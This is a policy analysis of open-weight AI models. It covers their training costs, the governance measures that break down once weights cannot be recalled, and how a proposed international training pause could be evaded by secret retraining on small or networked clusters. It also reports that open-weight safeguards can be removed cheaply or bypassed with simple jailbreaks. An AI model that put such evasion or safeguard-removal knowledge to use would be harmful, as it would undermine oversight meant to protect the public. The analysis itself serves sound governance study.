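| Train a 32B model from scratch on 6 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 810,000 | $5.6 million | $0.8 million |
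| Train DeepSeek-R1 (Epoch's estimate of the operations) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 million | $20 million | $2.8 million |
| Train a model the size of Kimi K3 from scratch on 30 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 13 million | $92 million | $13 million |

The token count in the last row is an assumption. The R1 row fits well with the 2.79 million GPU hours that DeepSeek reported for R1's base model.

The clinic could afford to fine-tune its model every month. A hospital group could pay for continued training to bring a model up to date with new drugs, but a model trained only on new text tends to forget some of what it learned earlier. The usual remedy is to mix in some of the original training data, which developers of open-weight models rarely publish.

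In distillation, generating the teacher model's answers can cost more than training the student. Four billion tokens would cost about $16,000 from V4-Pro at DeepSeek's new peak price, and about $200,000 from Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million. Anthropic's terms also forbid using its models' outputs to train competing models.

These figures leave out failed experiments, data and salaries, which for a company at the frontier cost much more than the final run. Z.ai's $400 million a year would pay for four runs of the size in the last row, but that money has to cover the company's other costs first.

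Public projects can fall behind even when they have enough money for chips. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than R1 used. It is much worse at reasoning because its first release had no comparable training in step-by-step problem solving. A government that wanted to replace Moonshot would need a similar research team as well as a supercomputer.

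### Training across many sites

If no single institution could afford a large enough cluster, several might combine their hardware, but exchanging data between sites would slow training. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange corrections to the weights after every step, and a step may take only a few seconds. For a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each, those corrections come to 64 GB. Sending them over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about eight and a half minutes, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

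In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a way around this, called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites average the changes in their weights. A delay of eight minutes hardly matters if it comes once every hour or two. The next year the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, with sites on three continents.

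That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a seventieth of what R1 needed. Training much larger models this way is difficult because, in the basic method, every site has to hold the whole model. A dozen universities with one or two good servers each could train a model with 32 billion parameters, but not Kimi K3, which takes up 1.56 TB before counting the extra memory that training needs. Thousands of people with gaming PCs certainly couldn't train Kimi K3 either.

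Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute across many sites than pretraining. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts at problems, and a site that does only this just has to receive new weights occasionally and send back text. A network of universities and hobbyists could therefore contribute more by improving an existing open-weight model of moderate size than by training a large new one.

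### New releases in the four cases

If OpenAI failed while its rivals carried on, its own open-weight models would have no successors, but other developers would keep releasing theirs and might do so slightly faster. They could still learn from Anthropic's and Google's models, and OpenAI's researchers and customers would be looking for new employers and providers.

A crash across the industry would slow releases the most. Investors value Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek at 46 to 163 times their revenue, and these companies couldn't keep training at their present scale if investors stopped funding them. Alibaba, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia have other income, but in a crash they would have less reason to spend it on models they give away. Public projects would probably survive, and cheap chips would help them. If renting a chip cost $1 an hour, a consortium of universities could pay to train another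 model like R1.

Another R1 would be much worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro, though, and everyone would still have K3.1 Pro. New models could come out every month for years after a crash without any of them being better than the best one people could already download. Small models could improve sooner, because distilling K3.1 Pro into something that fits on one graphics card would cost thousands of dollars, not millions. The clinic might well get a better model in the middle of a crash, while the hospital group with a big server waited years for one.

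A buyout, or a decision like Alibaba's, ends one developer's open releases without affecting the others. Users could cope if this happened to one developer at a time. But DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares, Z.ai already has, and shareholders in both may come to object to other companies earning money from models they paid to train. If those two and Moonshot all withheld the weights of their next flagship models, the best new open weights would come from companies like Amazon and Meta, which could also stop releasing them.

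Government orders could encourage or hinder the training of open-weight models. Lin and colleagues cite the June order against Anthropic as a reason for organisations to build their own models, and if more customers agreed, open developers would have more money. But the same order also took two of the strongest models whose outputs could be used to train others off the market for nearly three weeks. Limits on chips hinder open releases more directly. In November the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced Nvidia chips by renting data centres abroad. That will make training more expensive for them, but it may not stop them for long. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese-made processors.

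## Which governance measures depend on central control

Most current and proposed rules on advanced AI regulate what developers do. They are based on the assumption that a few identifiable organisations train the capable models, keep the only copies and run them for everyone else, and that regulating those organisations will therefore address the risk. One bill introduced in Congress in July focuses "only on the handful of companies" at the front of the field, as its co-sponsor Scott Franklin put it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

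Governance measures that depend on central control assume that a developer controls its model and can be held to rules. After an open-weight release, the developer no longer controls who can run the model. Only a few companies could have trained Kimi K3, but anyone with enough hardware can keep a copy and run it. If the developer collapses, the organisation that was supposed to follow the rules no longer exists. Tse and colleagues, who adapted a general risk-management framework to open-weight models, point out that many of the framework's procedures need a developer who can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release.

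### What each measure needs

Every measure needs a point of control, which is a person, company, facility or object through which it can take effect.

| Measure | Point of control | Open weights, developer still operating | Closed model, developer gone | Open weights, developer gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and banning users | Whoever runs the model | Hosts can do it, but not on users' own machines | A new owner can do it | Hosts can do it, but not on users' own machines |
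| Fixing safeguards after release | Whoever runs the model | The developer can publish a fix, which users can ignore | A new owner can do it | Hosts and volunteers can do it, but nobody has to |
| Withdrawing a model | Everyone with a copy | Hosts and download sites can drop it; private copies remain | The service ends unless someone buys it; the stored weights still need guarding | Hosts and download sites can drop it; private copies remain |
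| Pre-release testing | The developer | Works as it does for a closed model | Testers can check the model again before a new owner relaunches it | Too late to affect the release |
| Licensing | The developer or operator | Can prevent a release but not undo one | A new owner would need a licence | Could cover hosts |
| Training-compute thresholds | Owners of large clusters | Apply to new training | Apply to other developers' new training | Apply to other developers' new training |
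| Chip export controls | Chip makers, sellers and cloud companies | Slow new training and large-scale hosting | Same, though bankruptcy sales may scatter chips | Same, though bankruptcy sales may scatter chips |
| Liability | A company with money and a link to the harm | Victims can sue, but other people's changes blur the blame | Victims join the other creditors | Hosts, modifiers and users are left to sue |

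### After the weights are out

A company that serves a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and ban people who break its rules. Casper and colleagues explain that nobody can do this centrally for an open-weight model. A third-party host can do it for its own customers, but anyone it bans can switch to another host or run the weights on a rented server. The company renting out the server may know nothing about the model. Running a model on a local computer keeps a clinic's patient notes private, but it also hides what a criminal does with the model.

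Hosts also offer the best chance of fixing safeguards after release, because a host that installs a fix protects all its customers at once. If the developer is gone, someone else has to write the fix, usually without the original training data. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used base model can make many applications fail in the same way.

Withdrawing a model needs even more cooperation. A House bill would let the US government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). One letter to Anthropic was enough in June, but no order could reach every private copy of an open-weight model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build a "kill switch" into their models. Critics said the requirement would discourage open-source development, as Just Security's *The Governance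 Gap Mythos Exposed* recounts, and the governor vetoed the bill.

Even a closed model is hard to destroy with certainty. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that ordinary training leaves many copies and saved versions of a model on different chips, and that nobody knows how to prove to outsiders that all of them are gone. A bankruptcy court that wanted a dangerous model destroyed would face the same difficulty, and fewer staff would be left who remembered where the copies were.

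Liability works best when courts can identify who is responsible and that party can pay. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A developer that publishes weights could owe that duty too. But if one person strips the safeguards from a model, another builds it into an app, and a third uses the app for fraud, it is harder to decide who is accountable. Casper and colleagues note this problem with long supply chains, which often cross borders. If the developer is also bankrupt, its victims will probably recover only part of what it owes them, and the threat of a lawsuit can no longer make it more careful.

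### Before release

Testing and licensing apply to the developer while it still has the only copies of the model, so they can be as effective for an open-weight model as for a closed one. Mistakes are more serious with an open-weight model, though, because nobody can take the weights back once they are released. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a wider margin of safety for open-weight models, with a lower level of dangerous capability triggering concern.

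Testing an open-weight model is useful even if users can remove its safeguards afterwards, because tests also measure what the model can do, and testers can strip out the safeguards themselves first. If the stripped model can help someone make a virus, the developer should find out before publishing it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, answers the common objection that such testing is pointless by arguing that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for instance by fine-tuning. That reply is fairly weak, since the provider of a closed model can refuse the fine-tuning job or ban the customer.

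Licensing gives a regulator much less control once a developer has released a model's weights. Revoking an operator's licence could shut down a closed service, but revoking an open-weight developer's licence would stop its next model while people kept using the last one.

### What American rules cover

The US government's testing programme appears to leave out open-weight models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers can submit a model for assessment before release. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the assessment is classified and the order doesn't define which models count as "covered frontier models". MacCarthy wrote in August that the framework "apparently" excludes open weights, partly because Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies had campaigned against restrictions on them. AskFuzz's *US spares Chinese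 AI models from safety testing framework*, which seems to be a repost of a news report, suggests that Chinese models are excluded too.

If this is right, the framework has an odd gap, because it tests for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 has already shown against the Firefox browser. MacCarthy also finds it odd that Meta should have to test a closed version of its Muse Spark model more rigorously than a newer version whose weights it planned to publish. But the US government can't easily make Z.ai submit a model for testing before publishing it in China. MacCarthy proposes making testing a condition of access to the American market, which would give the government leverage over American hosts and cloud companies.

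Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring approval before a developer could release an advanced model.

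It isn't clear how any of the three would treat open weights. A power to block releases would work on Amazon or Meta unless the law exempted open-weight models, but it wouldn't stop Moonshot from publishing in China. Another weakness of the July version of the FRONTIER Act is that its requirements depend on the developer's size. Open-weight developers can get close to the frontier with much less money than OpenAI or Anthropic, so a very capable model could come from a company with lighter requirements.

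### A threshold that misses capable models

Governments often use the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough measure of risk, because developers can estimate it before they know what the model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market or society, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimates show that this threshold is now a poor way to separate strong models from weak ones.

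| Model | Released | Weights | Training operations | Index score | Above the EU line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | No |
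| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No |

Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and took about an eleventh as many operations to train. It scored less than two points lower, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Yet the presumption covers GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5. It would also cover a model like the original GPT-4, which scored 22 points below Kimi K2.5. The estimate of GPT-5's training operations is speculative, but GPT-5 would fall below the threshold only if that estimate were more than six times too high.

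Better training methods are part of the reason a capable model can stay under a training-compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways. For example, a developer can distil a stronger model, or let its own model reason for longer when answering, which adds no training compute. Fine-tuning can also add capabilities, and it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training.

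Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark scores and numbers of users, and it can change the threshold itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for pausing AI development, suggests adjusting a threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with fewer operations than before. Kimi K2.5 would be a good reason to lower the threshold, but Moonshot has already published the model's weights. A lower threshold could make the company test the model and report on it, but could not recall the weights.

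Some newer open-weight models may exceed the training-compute threshold anyway. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens, the run took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

### Duties without a provider

If Kimi K3 counts as a model with systemic risk under the EU AI Act, its provider has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider is the organisation that developed the model, or had it developed, and put it on the EU market under its own name. If that organisation, Moonshot, dissolved, there would be no obvious successor to take on these duties.

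A company that acquired Moonshot as a going concern would take on its obligations. The obligations are less clear for a company that bought only the weights from a bankrupt estate. It would probably become the provider if it offered Kimi K3 in the EU under its own name, but not if it only kept the files. Nobody needs to buy an open-weight model's files to use them, so there may be no buyer.

Providers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep the technical documents for ten years. That could leave regulators with a useful record. But the representative acts on the provider's instructions and can't retrain the model, and the appointment probably wouldn't outlast the company.

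Most of these duties also seem not to apply to hosts. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model to a public repository as the provider, not the company that runs the repository. The Act's duties on distributors cover companies that supply AI systems, which are finished products, rather than the models inside them. A host that sold access to Kimi K3 under Moonshot's name would therefore probably not become the model's provider.

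Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model can become a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. For Kimi K2.5, that would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or nearly $10 million of H100 time at the rent Patil paid. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, so almost nobody who fine-tunes the model would reach that threshold. Anyone who did would have duties only for the modification, so the original model would still have no provider.

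If the modifier can't find out how much computing the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²³ operations for a model without systemic risk. A hospital group that trained a 31-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of new medical text would use about 1.9 × 10²² operations, a little over half the threshold. With 200 billion tokens it would pass the threshold, and could become the provider of a general-purpose model if it also put the result on the market. It would be odd for a hospital group updating drug information to take on a provider's duties when someone who removed a much stronger model's safeguards using little computing took on none.

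The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which don't apply yet, require each member state to decide how a bankrupt provider's documents will stay available to the authorities. They don't make anyone else responsible for the system, and the rules for general-purpose models appear to contain nothing similar. The Commission can order a model's withdrawal or recall, but it can only address the order to the model's provider. If that provider no longer exists, national authorities could still act against products built on the model, but they would have to act against each product separately.

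Even a provider that is still operating has a lot of freedom. Just Security points out that neither the Act nor its compliance guidance specifies how far a company must reduce its model's risks.

### A pause on frontier training

An international pause is the hardest test of whether governance can work once capable models are public, because it would have to hold everywhere for years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for this halt, which the United States and China would lead.

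Article IV of the draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission. To make this enforceable, Article V moves every cluster with more computing power or accelerator memory than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

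The draft has separate rules for models made before the agreement. People may go on using them, but further training may not exceed 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues say that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using" models with published weights, but that governments can prevent large modifications.

This treaty would freeze open-weight capability in the sense used earlier. The clinic could keep its model, but Moonshot could not lawfully train another model on the scale of Kimi K2.5.

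#### The argument that released models defeat a pause

The case against a pause goes like this:

1. People already have copies of capable models, and nobody can recall them.
2. Running those models takes so little hardware that inspectors couldn't find everyone who does it.
3. The models are already dangerous enough to justify a pause, or people could make them so with modest further training.
4. A pause would therefore leave the danger in place and stop only developers who obey the law.

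The first premise is true, and the draft accepts it. The second is true of most models but not quite all. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, more than the 1.28 TB of memory on 16 H100s, so the server that AMD used for Kimi K3 would have to be in a monitored facility, though its owner could still run the model there. GLM-5.3 takes up about 743 GB and would fit on a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which is below both limits. The hobbyist who planned to run Kimi K3 slowly from ordinary memory would also stay below the limits, because the draft counts only the memory attached to AI chips.

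The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and whether that holds depends on the purpose of the pause. A pause meant to stop AI-assisted hacking would already fail, because people could go on using GLM-5.3 to attack browsers. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building something much more capable than today's models. Released models would prevent a pause from achieving that only if they can build such a system, or can quickly become able to.

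Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. That judgement is over a year old, and AI companies are trying hard to automate their own research. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, says that if someone released the weights of a model that could do this, it might become "effectively impossible" to stop people from running it. By MIRI's account, then, a pause has to begin before such a model becomes public. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by months, so an open release might soon follow a closed developer's success.

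#### The reply: a pause aims at new training

Supporters of a pause can accept that people will keep running old models, because training a better model takes far more hardware than running one. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. Large clusters are also easier to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably use signs such as power consumption to locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

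The time a job would take on the largest unmonitored cluster gives an idea of how well the limits fit together. The figures below assume that 16 H100s use 8-bit arithmetic at half their maximum rate, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic:

| Job | Operations | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 31B model on the clinic's letters | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | No permission needed | 15 minutes |
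| Distil R1 into a 32B model | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | No permission needed | 14 hours |
| Train a 31B model on 100 billion new tokens | 1.9 × 10²² | Inspectors must approve | 14 days |
| Reach the limit for existing models | 10²³ | Banned above this | 73 days |
| Reach the limit for new models | 10²⁴ | Banned above this | 2 years |
| Repeat Kimi K2.5's training | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Banned | 12 years |
| Repeat GPT-5's training | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Banned | 132 years |

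The limit on new models fits the hardware limit well, since a person with 16 chips would need two years to break it. The limit on existing models fits poorly, because someone could reach it in under eleven weeks on hardware that no inspector monitors and then keep training. This could matter, since Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.2's base model through further training alone.

Limited memory would make it hard to retrain the largest models in secret. Ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, so a secret project with 1.28 TB of memory could train a model of about 80 billion parameters. It could retrain Gemma 4 31B but would struggle with Kimi K3, unless it trained only a small set of added weights. Lowering the size limit on unmonitored clusters would strengthen the treaty, but inspectors would then have to find more clusters, including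 smaller ones.

Small clusters could also work together over the internet. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could in principle reach 10²⁵ operations in 73 days, with hardware costing about $50 million, which a government could afford but hobbyists could not. The draft forbids such networks and bans research that would improve them, while Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for the traffic these networks produce.

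#### Better algorithms on small hardware

Improved methods would wear down any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Sixteen H100s can do about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, so a rough formula gives the time until they could match a much larger run:

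> years of progress needed = log(operations in the large run ÷ 5 × 10²³) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

| Size of run to match, with today's methods | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 10²⁶ operations | 4.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 10²⁷ operations | 6.9 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |

A pause that limited only chips might therefore last a few years, but MIRI wants one that could last for decades. Lowering the hardware limit to keep up wouldn't work for long. If the limit fell threefold a year, it would drop from 16 H100s to about a fifth of one in four years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then the limit would cover some gaming computers, perhaps including the clinic's. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home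 computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Article VIII of the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because chip limits alone would not be enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past innovations could have been developed under various compute caps, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For the same reason, it predicts that US chip export controls will have little effect on such progress in rival countries.

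Restricting research is the least certain part of the plan. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, and most people would stop if their work became illegal and nobody would fund or publish it. If they did, the figures in the table would be too pessimistic, since they assume that progress continues at its usual pace. But a few people with ordinary computers may be enough to develop a useful idea, and inspectors can't easily tell what someone is thinking about. If an open-weight model could do the research itself, tracking researchers would achieve much less.

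The draft's limits are also becoming outdated. It based them on the algorithms of mid-2025, and MIRI's May 2026 summary still gave the same ones. By the draft's own threefold estimate of algorithmic progress, a training run of 10²⁴ operations now produces a model that would have taken more than 3 × 10²⁴ then, about as much as DeepSeek used for V3. The treaty would let its technical body lower the limits quickly, but the United States and China could each veto a lasting change.

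#### Countries that stay out, and chips that get away

A pause in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. MIRI argues that a treaty wouldn't need every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter AI development elsewhere. This is plausible for large training runs as long as few companies can make the chips, but Meituan's training run on Chinese processors suggests that more companies now can.

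An industry crash would make a pause on frontier training easier to adopt but harder to enforce. With investors gone, fewer companies could afford such training, so governments would have less of it to stop and would face fewer lobbyists. But lenders would sell accelerators cheaply to universities, hospital groups and buyers abroad, and Barnett warns that chips spread this widely may be impossible to recover. A government that wanted to keep the option of a pause would need a record of who bought the chips, started before the sales began.

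## Governing models that cannot be recalled

Governments have not agreed to a pause, and developers keep publishing weights that nobody can take back. People worried about models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 have three options left: try to make models safer before publication, restrict where people get and use them afterwards, or, assuming they will spread, strengthen whatever they could damage.

### Before anyone can download it

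To learn how dangerous an open-weight model could become, a developer has to test more than the version it plans to publish. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety work, which included training the model to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on practical problems in risky areas of biology, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's closed frontier models and about the same as other leading open-weight models. OpenAI decided that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than what was already available, and released it.

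That comparison is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already online. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that the baseline shifts with each release. If every developer accepts a small increase in risk over the best model already available, a dozen releases could add up to a large increase without any company appearing reckless.

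Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show a system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. Testers who fail to get dangerous help from a model may just have run out of time. Zhang therefore wants developers to specify the attacker each test represents, including that attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test in which untrained students have one weekend is weak evidence of what a funded group could do in a year.

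Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that this has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One filtering method used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. If that share held for a run the size of Kimi K3's, filtering would cost under $1 million at the rental rate Patil paid. But the method also discarded many harmless documents, and a different filter didn't work when researchers applied it to gpt-oss.

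Filtering seems to last best when it removes a whole scientific field. It does much less for general habits, such as refusing harmful requests, and it may not suit hacking, because someone who repairs a flaw needs to know most of what an attacker knows. Z.ai says on its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. Filtering the pre-training text might not have prevented this, because the improvement came from practice at tasks.

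Some researchers are trying to erase dangerous knowledge from trained models, or to build safeguards that survive tampering. Özcan and colleagues say it is too early to dismiss these methods, but critics have found that they either weaken useful abilities or don't remain effective. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make safeguards difficult to remove.

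Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards currently costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a November report led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Many attackers wouldn't need to spend even that, because Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on, though Anthropic was testing its own product. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that the older GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

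### Two weeks in August

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. Axios reported that Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

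Delaying publication gives the developer time to watch what partners do with the model, strengthen the safeguards, or decide not to publish. Software makers can also start fixing flaws before everyone has the model that finds them.

Two weeks is a short delay for a safety evaluation. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were released. If Z.ai had waited five weeks and given CAISI access from the start, the results might have been ready before the release. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 lists scores on hacking benchmarks but no findings from the safety evaluation, so it is hard to tell what the delay changed.

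Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so the release did not include the screening and monitoring systems. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or changed the model.

The developer's decision before publication is the only measure that can cover every future copy of a model. But it works only if every capable developer makes a similar decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan et al., 2025) finds no common standard for when a model is safe to publish, and proposes one with stricter conditions for more capable models.

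They also suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users, though Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved researchers and the weights still leaked.

### The American argument over bans

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the chronology in ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot on 22 July of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Moonshot had denied distillation the day before. Several researchers doubted there had been enough time for it between Fable 5's release and K3's completion.

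Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump to oppose a ban. On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared a letter from 25 companies and organisations, and by the following Tuesday it had 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions", to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and to deal with unlawful distillation through targeted legal measures. Many of them, including Nvidia, Meta and Mistral, had money at stake.

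Anthropic didn't sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that a ban on use by American businesses would shield companies like his from competition but do nothing about criminals, since they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

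Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, a danger that doesn't depend on whether the weights are open. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too. He also has a commercial interest in this position, since limits on chips and distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

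Senator Tom Cotton urged a ban on Chinese models for federal agencies and contractors, arguing that they might contain backdoors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

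The November report came from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the House committees on homeland security and on the Chinese Communist Party. Its twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, building American open-weight models, and keeping a "bill of materials" for AI (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

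The chairmen compare these models with network equipment from Huawei. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is useful for thinking about dependence. If anything, a Chinese model is harder to find than a radio on a mast, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. But criminals could still use GLM-5.3 after contractors removed Chinese models from their systems.

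The chairmen note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American companies would lose access to future models but could keep running the ones they already had.

### How far a ban could reach

MacCarthy opposes banning open-weight models as a category but would ban any model that fails a safety assessment. He argues that such a ban could work without being perfect. Most people get models from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. He points out that governments also ban guns and child abuse images, even though some people break those laws.

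A ban would reach users such as Airbnb. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American providers' servers, and its assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The size of the best models would also make a ban more effective. Kimi K3 needs a server with eight accelerators, so most of its users have to go through a host or a cloud company. A ban would have much less effect on a model that fits on a gaming card.

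The tools officials have mentioned would not effectively ban Chinese open-weight models by themselves. Z.ai is already on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, but the list mainly restricts what people may export to a company and doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models. Sanctions could bar Americans from doing business with a developer, but Airbnb and DoorDash hadn't paid a Chinese developer. An effective ban would probably need a new rule covering platforms, hosts and users.

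Even then, determined users would have copies. Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month. Automated systems probably account for many of those, but if only one download in a thousand left a complete copy, there would be about 400 copies. Chinese platforms and foreign hosts could also keep offering the model. MacCarthy accepts that companies and customers outside American jurisdiction are the real gap in enforcement, and he proposes cooperating with China to address it.

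Other countries may not want to cooperate with a ban. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that people will adopt the best models wherever they come from. It compares a ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States, which left American buyers with higher prices and less choice while Chinese cars spread elsewhere. This is a strong argument against banning models because they are Chinese, but a weaker one against banning a model that failed a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, since other governments would have their own reasons to restrict it.

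The effect of an imperfect ban depends mostly on the kind of harm. If a ban deterred nine out of ten people who would have used a model for fraud, it would prevent a lot of fraud. But an engineered pandemic needs only one group with one copy, and that group would go to the trouble of getting it. A ban also takes the model away from law-abiding defenders sooner than from attackers.

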